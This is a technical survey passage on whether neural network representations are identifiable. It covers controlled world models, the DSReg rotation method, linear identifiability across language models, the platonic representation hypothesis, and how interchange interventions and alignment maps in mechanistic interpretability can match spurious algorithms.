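For the two balls with ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.009 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.05 and the bound is 0.06, which is small compared with their total variance of 2. But computing δ requires ρ, which is a property of the unobserved variables. The bound also does not show how much data or training is needed to make δ small. The balance between the two terms matters in practice. When the Gaussian term had half the total weight, the representation kept almost no information about the latent variables.

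### Predicting the effects of untried actions

An encoder may recover the state of the world without the model learning how actions change that state. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* gives conditions for recovering both. The latent state changes according to

z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + ξ_t,

where a_t is the action and ξ_t is Gaussian noise. A predictor takes the current representation and the action, and training minimises its error in predicting the next representation. As before, the representations must have a standard Gaussian distribution. Here, though, the variables may influence one another through A, and they may change at different rates within limits.

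The first condition concerns how predictable each direction in the latent space is, measured as the share of its variance at the next step that can be predicted from the current state and action. The smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. For example, if the most predictable direction has a share of 81%, every other direction needs more than about 66%. Otherwise, a nonlinear function of the most predictable variable might be easier to predict than a true variable.

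A smoothly rolling ball fails this test. Its current position and velocity determine its next position exactly, so the largest share is 100%, and the square of its position is just as predictable. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and in experiments the error changed smoothly as the data crossed the threshold.

The second condition concerns the actions. Even among moments when the state is the same, the actions must vary in every possible direction. Suppose a ball obeys

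z_{t+1} = 0.9z_t + 0.4a_t + noise,

and a policy always pushes it back towards the centre with a_t = −z_t. The expected next position is then 0.5z_t. The correct predictor, 0.9z + 0.4a, fits these data perfectly, but so do 0.5z and 1.3z + 0.8a. If the ball is at the centre and someone gives it a push of 1, the three predictors give 0.4, 0 and 0.8. More data from the same policy would never reveal which is right.

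Suppose the policy adds random variation with standard deviation σ to each push. A predictor that misjudges the effect of a push by c, while still fitting the policy's usual response, adds c²σ² to its training error. If the pushes varied around their usual values with a standard deviation of 1, the added error would be c², which is larger by a factor of 1/σ². With σ = 0.1 and c = 0.4, an added error of 0.0016 on the training policy becomes 0.16 on the wider range of actions. The noise in this example has a variance of about 0.75, so the smaller error would be easy to miss. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but does not show that training will produce it.

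The experiments varied σ while keeping the overall spread of actions the same, using four nonlinear observation maps. With σ = 0, the models predicted the outcomes of the policy's own actions accurately but were badly wrong about other actions. Their representations of the state remained accurate throughout. As σ increased, the errors on other actions fell, and the models learned to separate the effects of state and action. A planner that used the models to choose among a fixed set of action sequences ended far from its goals when σ was low, but had almost no error when σ was high.

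A successful linear probe for the state is therefore no evidence that the model correctly predicts what an action would do. The robot-arm experiment supports the same remedy for a different reason, because random exploration also fits LeJEPA's assumptions better than a goal-directed policy does.

### Undoing the rotation

Neither training term changes under a rotation, so undoing a rotation requires other evidence. DSReg, the method Zheng and colleagues motivated with the cup and the knife, uses the set of observed variables that each latent variable affects. Suppose the first jostled ball affects one block of 100 pixels and the second affects a different block of 100. The true variables, z₁ and z₂, then have 200 links to the pixels. The mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 each affect both blocks, for a total of 400 links. DSReg looks for the rotation with the fewest links.

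If the representation is already correct up to a rotation, this choice recovers every variable up to order and sign under two conditions. The first is that no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels. This is weaker than the sparsity condition in the earlier example of the lamps and sensors. For example, a room's brightness may affect every pixel as long as each ball affects a different, smaller set.

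The second condition is that the effects of different variables on a pixel do not cancel. More exactly, if a fixed weighted sum of a pixel's derivatives with respect to the variables that affect it is zero in every state, then all the weights must be zero. A sensor that records z₁ + z₂ violates this condition, because a single mixed variable can replace two true ones. In simulations, adding a small nonlinear component to the observations was enough to recover the variables well.

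The rolling ball violates the second condition, even if earlier training has recovered its position p and velocity v up to a rotation. Every pixel in the second frame depends only on p + 0.1v, so the pixel's response to p is always ten times its response to v. As with the earlier sparsity method, a wrong pair of variables is then exactly as sparse as the right one, so DSReg does not favor the pair that isolates velocity.

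To apply the method, which needs no labels or decoder, Zheng and colleagues freeze a trained encoder and sample points in its representation space. Around each point, they fit a linear regression from the representation to the observations, using nearby examples. The coefficients estimate how strongly each observed variable responds to each coordinate. Because noisy estimates are rarely exactly zero, the method chooses the rotation that minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values rather than the number of links.

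They scored the result by pairing each true variable with a different learned coordinate and averaging the absolute correlations. A score of 1 means a perfect one-to-one match.

| Rendered images | True variables | Score before DSReg | Score after DSReg | Variance a linear map explains, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions of varying intensity | 8 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 92% |
| Coloured objects, each on its own lane | 8 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 92% |
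| 3DShapes: one object in a coloured room | 6 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 86% |

The last column does not change because a rotation neither adds nor removes information, but the variables become much easier to read. On the first two image sets, the researchers used a handful of labels to choose one coordinate for each variable and fit its scale. This readout was worse than always guessing the average before DSReg, but explained about 88% and 90% of the variance afterwards.

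In a simulated test, DSReg scored 0.90, while three standard methods that use only the distribution of the representation, including one for linear ICA, scored between 0.62 and 0.64. This supports the claim that the extra evidence comes from the observations. Separate coordinates also helped when a controller could use only a few of them. With encoders trained on images, the control error fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

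DSReg can't repair a poor representation. On images of simple sprites, a linear map from the encoder's output explained only about 53% of the variance in the true variables, and the matching score after DSReg was 0.60. When two variables affected the same observations, the method separated the pair from the other variables but did not separate the two from each other. All the tests used simulated or rendered data, and two of the three image sets in the table gave each variable its own part of the picture, which favours the method. Even a perfect result leaves each coordinate unlabelled and its sign arbitrary.

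### Using sensors to fix part of the state

Sensor readings can be used during training to fix what part of a learned representation stands for. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* describes a world model for robots with sensors that measure their own physical state, such as joint positions. The model compresses the output of a pretrained image network into a smaller latent state. One training term makes part of that state match the sensor readings from the same moment and differ from readings at other moments. Another trains the model to predict the next readings.

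The affine guarantee for the matched part, mentioned in the first section, requires that different latent states lead to distinguishable observations and futures, and that training match the distribution of the data and nearly minimise the matching term. The variables need not be Gaussian. When these conditions hold, the sensor readings can serve as labels for working out the affine map, so the quantities in this part of the state can be named.

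In simulated manipulation tasks, linear probes recovered physical quantities more accurately from this model than from the baseline models. Removing the sensor-based terms hardly affected the quality of the reconstructed images but made the robot less successful. A model can therefore preserve the appearance of a scene while losing some of the structure a controller needs. The affine guarantee covers only quantities the sensors measure, so it does not cover, for example, the position of a cup that no sensor tracks.

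## Whether separately trained networks learn the same representation

Statistical identifiability requires only that separate training runs agree with one another, whether or not they match the world. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a result of this kind for a broad family of classifiers and language models. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, a single invertible matrix turns one network's last-layer representation into the other's. The proof makes no assumption about how the world produces the data. The guarantee is much weaker when the outputs match only approximately, and it needs strong extra conditions to hold in earlier layers.

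### Why equal outputs force a linear relation

Most classifiers and language models end in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, its last-layer representation. It also stores a vector g(y) of the same length for each possible output y. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σₖ exp(f(x)·g(k)),

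where k runs over all the outputs. Now suppose a second network, with functions f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities.

1. Choose a reference output y₀ and divide the probability of y by that of y₀. The sum cancels, and taking logarithms gives log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. The left-hand side is the same for both networks, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
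3. Do this for M different outputs. Make the M differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L, and build L′ from the second network in the same way. The M equations then read Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L and L′ are invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A depends only on the output vectors, so it is the same for every input, however complicated f and f′ are.

For example, suppose two networks sort films of the rolling ball into three classes. In both, the log-odds of the second class against the first equal p, and those of the third against the first equal p + v. One network might store (p, v) and use the output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The other might store (p, p + v) and use (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two networks give every film the same class probabilities, but only the first has a coordinate for velocity. The formula for A translates the second network's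 representation into the first's by keeping its first number and subtracting that number from its second to get v.

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement in step 4 the diversity condition. It needs at least M + 1 outputs, and their vectors must not all lie in a smaller flat subspace. Language models easily have enough outputs. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 50,000 tokens but a representation with only hundreds or thousands of dimensions (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*). The theorem also covers GPT-3, BERT (which fills in missing words) and contrastive methods that pick out the true continuation of an image from a set of distractors. An image classifier with ten classes and a 64-dimensional representation fails the condition. Its ten outputs supply only nine independent differences, so equal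 probabilities fix at most nine directions and leave at least 55 free.

### The first experiments

Roeder and colleagues measured agreement between two networks' representations with canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of one network's features that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. An average correlation of 1 means the two representations are linearly related.

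They began with a case that met every assumption. Two networks with different starting weights learned to sort points in a plane into 18 classes, using two features each. The average correlation reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They then trained networks to match the top half of a small photograph to its bottom half. Agreement between runs rose during training and was higher with more data and with wider networks.

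Finally, they compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers were more linearly related to each other than three earlier layers were, as expected from a theorem that covers only the last layer. But the four models have representations of different widths, so no invertible matrix can relate them, and they compared only the directions in which each representation varied most. The result therefore suggests that agreement extends somewhat beyond what the theorem covers, but it does not directly test the theorem.

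### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Two real networks never give exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks with nearly equal probabilities can have very different representations. They measured the difference in probabilities by the KL divergence, averaged over inputs.

The construction rearranges the output vectors and the representations together. Suppose two networks each have two features and four labels, with output vectors pointing north, east, south and west. In that order, the labels are cat, dog, truck, ship in the first network and cat, truck, dog, ship in the second. Each picture's representation has length 1 and points the same way as its label's vector. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Cat and truck point in opposite directions in the first network, and any linear map would keep them opposite or send both to zero, but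 in the second network they are at right angles.

If the output vectors have length 3, both networks give a picture of a cat a 91% probability of being a cat and a 4.5% probability of being a ship. The first network gives 4.5% to dog and 0.2% to truck, while the second gives 0.2% to dog and 4.5% to truck. The KL divergence between their predictions is 0.13. If the output vectors have length 12, both networks give "cat" more than 99.99% and the divergence falls to 0.00007, although the representations have not changed.

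This does not contradict the linear theorem, which uses the ratio between every pair of outputs, including very unlikely ones. At length 12, the log-ratio of dog to truck for the cat picture is 12 in one network and −12 in the other. This difference adds little to the KL divergence, which weights each output by its probability.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs with output vectors of increasing length. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. So when each input has one correct label, two networks can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have representations that no linear map relates. The same problem may arise in language models, since often only a few next tokens are plausible.

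It is less clear whether training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two features on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the two representations was only 0.55. The networks' outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that equal performance does not guarantee equal representations, but it is not a natural example of the theorem.

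They also found a measure of output difference that does limit the difference in representations. It compares log-probabilities, so an unlikely output counts as much as a likely one. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of features. With 768 features, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065, and the two CIFAR-10 networks were 1.55 apart. In a simpler task with 20 random seeds for each network width, wider networks were closer to each other on this measure and had more similar representations. Training may therefore make large networks agree more than the theory requires.

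### Earlier layers and the remaining rotation

Interpretability researchers often study a network's middle layers, where the linear theorem does not apply. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to these layers with a definition of statistical identifiability that allows a mismatch of up to a tolerance ε between two runs on essentially every input. The tolerance does not cover imperfect training, because the definition compares only runs that reach the lowest possible loss.

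Split a network at some layer, so that f computes the layer from the input and g computes the output from the layer. If two runs have the same outputs, then g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), and so

f′(x) = g′⁻¹(g(f(x))).

The translation between the two layers is therefore g′⁻¹∘g. Suppose g and g′ are smooth and invertible, and neither stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. The translation then changes distances by at most a factor of (1 + L)². A map that almost preserves distances is close to a rigid motion, meaning a combination of rotation, reflection and shift. Nelson and colleagues obtain

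ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two representations and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The guarantee is a match up to a rigid transformation, which is stronger than a match up to a linear map, but the error bound is useful only if the later layers barely change distances. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so keeping the error below a tenth of Δ requires that the later layers change distances by no more than about 0.0014%. With a change of 1%, the bound exceeds Δ and is uninformative. The later layers must also discard no information, which is doubtful in a network that reduces a long text to a prediction of one token. The proof seems not to fully cover language models, because it treats the last layer as the shared output, but two runs share that layer only up to a linear map, which may itself distort distances.

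A small test gave more support to the qualitative prediction. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders to compress each handwritten digit into two numbers, and varied how far the decoder could distort distances. The less it distorted them, the more closely the pair's codes agreed after the best rigid alignment, even though the decoders that distorted least also reconstructed the digits worst.

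To remove the rotation, they whiten each network's representation separately and apply linear ICA to it. This works even if the representation does not contain truly independent sources. If two clouds of points differ only by a rotation, any rule that picks axes based on a cloud's shape will pick matching axes in both, provided that the shape distinguishes some axes from the rest. The two representations then match up to the order and sign of their coordinates, with an error that grows in proportion to ε when ε is small.

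The table gives the average mismatch between pairs of trained networks, as a fraction of the largest distance between two representations. Pythia-160M is a small language model, a masked autoencoder fills in missing patches of images, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier.

| Pair | Reordering and sign flips only | ICA, then reordering | Best rigid map with scaling | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
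| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

For the masked autoencoders, ICA achieved 59% of the improvement that the best rigid map gave, but for Pythia it achieved only 25%. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent. That seems generous, since an error of 13% of the largest distance is not small, and they fitted and measured the maps on the same data. They also compared Pythia and ResNet only at the last layer before the output, so they did not test the theorem about the middle layers of language models.

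ICA can also bring a representation closer to the world's variables if the observation map also nearly preserves distances. On the 3DShapes images, it raised an ordinary autoencoder's score for holding one true variable per coordinate from 0.34 to 0.79, but on photographs of a real robot arm, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. In a large model of cell images, ICA's axes helped a classifier that splits on one coordinate at a time detect whether researchers had disrupted a gene. For the gene MTOR, the classifier's score (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.663 to 0.705. The choice of axes contributed to this gain, since whitening alone gave 0.690 and whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.679.

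### The platonic representation hypothesis

None of these theorems covers two networks that learned different tasks from different kinds of data. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues nevertheless proposed that the representations of such networks approach a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even when one processes images and the other text. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis.

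Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) describe and repeat the original test in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, comparing 204 pairs of models. One score counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both representations. Others compare the whole pattern of similarities or distances among the items. On the raw scores, larger and better language models matched the vision models more closely.

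Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons why these scores can rise without convergence. Global scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and the excess grows with the number of features per item. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, then repeating the whole procedure, including the search over layers. A score counts as zero unless it exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

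After this correction, most of the global trend disappeared. The correlation between a language model's capability and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common global measure and from 0.89 to 0.39 on another. On a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how close those items are.

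In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once: the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas the other scores are global and use distances. So they built a global score that ignores distances. For each representation, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counted the links shared by the trees of two representations. This score also rose with model size after the correction, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

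When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement fell sharply. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 39%, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. A stricter test inevitably lowers the scores, but they also rose less steeply with model size as the test became stricter. They found the same pattern with video and text.

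The evidence for global agreement is weaker than the high correlation suggests, because the tree score partly remeasures local agreement. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. There is strong evidence that the networks share neighbours, since this result survived the correction in both papers, but not that they share a single geometry.

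Neighbour scores also don't measure linear identifiability. Multiplying one coordinate by 100 is a linear map, but it can change every item's nearest neighbours, while a slight nonlinear distortion can leave most of them unchanged. Because a rotation preserves all distances, even perfect agreement on geometry would not determine what any single coordinate means.

### How agreement helps a reader

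Suppose a researcher has found weights w such that w·f(x) gives the ball's speed in one network. If a second network has exactly the same outputs and both meet the diversity condition, then f = Af′, and the weights Aᵀw give the speed in the second network. The researcher can compute A from the two sets of output vectors, without any more labelled films, and can do the same for any other network that meets these conditions.

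However, agreement between networks cannot supply that first reading. The autoencoders that compressed handwritten digits agreed best when they reconstructed the digits worst, and even when they agreed, neither of the two numbers had a meaning that a person would recognise.

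## Whether one trained network has only one correct interpretation

Agreement between networks does not determine what any one of them computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network runs. They can record all its activations and change any of them while keeping its weights fixed. A full explanation includes the algorithm and the location of each of its variables in the network. Even with complete access, many incompatible explanations of the same network pass the usual tests. If nothing limits how researchers translate activations into variables, they can match almost any algorithm for a task to almost any network that performs it.

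### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Suppose a network receives four symbols, a, b, c and d, and outputs "yes" if (a = b) = (c = d), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether a = b, then whether c = d, and then compares the two results.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, construct a small network that runs this algorithm. The four neurons in its first layer compute

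max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d), max(0, d − c).

The first two neurons are both zero if a = b, and otherwise one of them is positive. The other two do the same for c and d, and later layers compare the pairs.

An interchange intervention tests whether the first two neurons play the role of "a = b". We first run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1). The first layer holds (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is "no". We then run it on a source input, (1, 0, 1, 1), for which the first layer holds (1, 0, 0, 0). When we copy the first two activations from the source run into the base run, the layer holds (1, 0, 0, 1) and the output becomes "yes". The algorithm also outputs "yes" if we change "a = b" from true to false and leave "c = d" false, because the two results then agree.

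Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree after every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues recount that earlier work on a network trained for this task found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but did find a match after rotating a layer's activations. That rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function φ from a network's activations to the variables of a proposed explanation. Suppose φ turns the base activations into (u, w) and the source activations into (u′, w′), where u is the variable under test. The swap then gives the network the activations φ⁻¹(u′, w). Distributed alignment search trains φ to make as many swaps as possible succeed.

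### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways to explain a network's behaviour. In the first, "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret its neurons. In the second, "what-then-where", they start from a candidate algorithm and search for activations that match its variables under interchange interventions.

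They counted the explanations that met each strategy's criteria in their very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first strategy found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. They tested the second strategy with only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

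Two analysts can interpret the same neuron differently. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. An analyst who counts any activation above 0.5 as "true" will call the neuron an OR gate, while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will call it an AND gate.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the second strategy. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

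These totals partly overstate the disagreement, because a circuit with an extra, idle connection counts as a separate circuit. They also omit many candidates, because the search skipped the densest circuits in the larger networks and never spread one logic gate over several neurons when it interpreted circuits. More seriously, two different algorithms both passed a causal test perfectly in the same network.

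### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can check whether different circuits serve the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". An automated search, run separately on tokens of different frequencies, produced 75 circuits.

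The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency, but connections the search found for one frequency also helped with the others. In models above 70 million parameters, a core that appeared at most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The location of the mechanism was ambiguous here, though the computation may not have been. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that the alternative circuits in its experiments were not functionally interchangeable.

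Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives within small groups of neurons. One question had the answer "Scar" but required the model to first identify Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. When Yavuz gave 12 chosen neurons the activations they have when the question is simply who the main character is, the model preferred "Simba". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, such swaps changed the preferred answer for 28 of 32 questions, while swapping random neurons never did.

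Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This rules out all 12 neurons being indispensable, but it doesn't necessarily mean there are two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were close to additive, so each subset may supply enough of the same signal to change the answer.

A second experiment shows how the choice of intervention can mislead. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly constant across questions. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

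### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

Suppose a circuit for the task (a = b) = (c = d) stores m, which is true if a = b, and y, the final answer, which the circuit computes in a single step. It outputs y and never uses m. Geiger and colleagues give such a circuit as an example where many people would deny that the three-step algorithm is present.

We can still find that algorithm with a nonlinear alignment map. Let φ(m, y) = (m, [m = y]), where [m = y] is the truth value of m = y. Since y indicates whether the two pairs agree, [m = y] is true exactly when c = d. For a base input with m true and y false, φ gives (true, false). Replacing the first variable with "false" gives (false, false). The inverse map turns this into m = false and y = true, so the circuit outputs "yes", as the algorithm requires.

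Every other swap works too, but the inverse map does the final comparison, which the circuit never performs on its stored values. No linear map could pass this test, because changing m from true to false must sometimes raise y and sometimes lower it, whereas a linear map would always shift y in the same direction. More generally, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable.

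In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens with any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs are countable. Text qualifies because one could list all finite strings, and so do digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of transformers, the usual architecture for language models, when the weights are random and the activations have unlimited precision. Earlier success in reconstructing texts from their embeddings suggests that it is nearly true in practice.
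3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output. A narrow final layer can make some tokens impossible to rank first, but this seems to be rare.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer. Large networks easily meet this condition for most reasonable algorithms.
5. The network performs the task correctly. Researchers rarely try to explain how a network does something it can't do.

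Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes the network and the algorithm agree after every swap, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs. Such a map exists because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. By the second assumption, a layer's activations determine the input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's variable from the input and put it in one coordinate, leaving the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the inverse map can send the new combination of coordinates to activations that produce the required output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

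The theorem shows that passing the test gives no information about the algorithm when φ can be anything. It does not imply that every network contains every algorithm in a useful form.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training could find such maps. They began with a three-layer network that performed the equality task almost perfectly on vectors of numbers, and compared three kinds of map. The identity map, which requires each variable to have its own neurons, generally gave the worst match. Linear maps did better, but their accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer. Nonlinear maps, built from an invertible neural network, were nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using linear maps would therefore conclude that the equality variables are easier to find in the early layers, while one using nonlinear maps would see no difference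 between layers.

They got these results for two algorithms, one that computes both equalities first and one that computes only a = b first. A third algorithm copies a and then does the rest in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give, with all three kinds of map. The layers seemed to contain the value of a, so Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but a trained map of fixed size may be far from it.

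The most complex nonlinear map achieved interchange intervention accuracy above 80% even on networks with random weights, which had never learned the equality task.

The same thing happened with language models on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and could align the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. They could also align it with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task, though less accurately than with the randomly initialized models.

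The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training, so its accuracy did not show that the model had learned the task. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's did and was nearly perfect only at the end. This is evidence that the linear map was tracking something the model had learned, although the map sometimes scored higher than the model.

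### The dispute over powerful probes

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones would exclude the lookup tables. The usual justification for this restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, such as single directions. The hypothesis has worked well for many variables, including sentiment, truthfulness and grammatical number. Geiger and colleagues add that later layers are likely to find information easy to use if a linear map can extract it.

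The hypothesis has exceptions, at least in small networks. Some recurrent networks that repeat sequences store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction, and no linear map separates the two. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions but can still fit a broader version of the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly, but researchers who look only for linear variables are unlikely to find one. A linear map may miss variables that the network uses, while a sufficiently flexible map finds variables whether or not the network uses them. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma.

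Researchers had already argued about this for probes, which read activations without changing them. A powerful probe may compute or memorise a variable when the network has done neither, while a weak probe may fail to extract a variable that is there. Some researchers proposed checking whether the same probe can learn arbitrary labels, which would reveal its capacity to memorise. Others proposed reporting accuracy together with the probe's complexity, or measuring how compactly a probe can describe the labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, the field never settled on an answer. Interchange interventions seemed to avoid the problem because they test what the network does with a variable, but the alignment map they use raises the same problem.

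### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that nonlinear probes could recover the state of each square, labelled as black, white or empty, from the model's activations much better than linear probes could. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

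A little algebra explains how both results can be true. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour of the piece, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = t · s.

Suppose the activations contain s along one direction and t along another. To read out colour, a probe must give s a positive weight on black's turns and a negative weight on white's. A linear probe can't do this because its weights are fixed, but a nonlinear probe can multiply s by t.

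Labelling squares as black or white describes the same board as labelling them as the current player's or the opponent's, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two. Yet the network appears to contradict the linear representation hypothesis under the black and white labels and to confirm it under the others. A researcher who tried only linear maps and black and white labels might have concluded that the network had no good model of the board.

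One reason to prefer "mine" and "theirs" is that the same rule then covers both players, since a legal move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own. Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's predicted moves by shifting its activations along the directions they had found, which supports their description over the other as an account of what the network uses. But finding that description took a good guess about the variables, which they could not have derived from a rule about linearity.

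### False variables that linear maps can find

Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented grammar rule in which sentences about a man take "is" and sentences about a woman take "are". A competent language model does not follow this rule.

Suppose one layer contains two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and later layers ignore it. The second, n, controls the verb, which is "are" if n is positive and "is" if n is negative. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 in both cases. Now use the linear alignment map

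φ(g, n) = (g, n − 2g).

For "man", φ gives (−1, 1). Replacing the first value with the one from "woman" gives (1, 1), which the inverse map turns into g = 1 and n = 3, so the verb changes to "are". Putting the first value from "man" into the pair for "woman" gives n = −5, so the verb stays "is". Both results match the invented rule because the map ties g, which the network does not use, to n, which controls the verb.

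Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments with Pythia-1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced strong effects that followed the invented rule.

A more worrying case involved a variable that researchers had good reason to expect. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might record that the last digits sum to more than 9 and carry a 1. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to find it. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map had picked out, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model did not depend on them, but not proof, because other parts of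 a network can sometimes compensate for a deletion. The geometry was further evidence. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas for genuine subject-verb agreement the two could line up.

### Asking more of an explanation

Another way to reject a spurious map is to test it on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps had succeeded on held-out sentences with names that appeared in training, but their accuracy was low on sentences with new names. A useful test therefore has to change whatever the map could have memorised.

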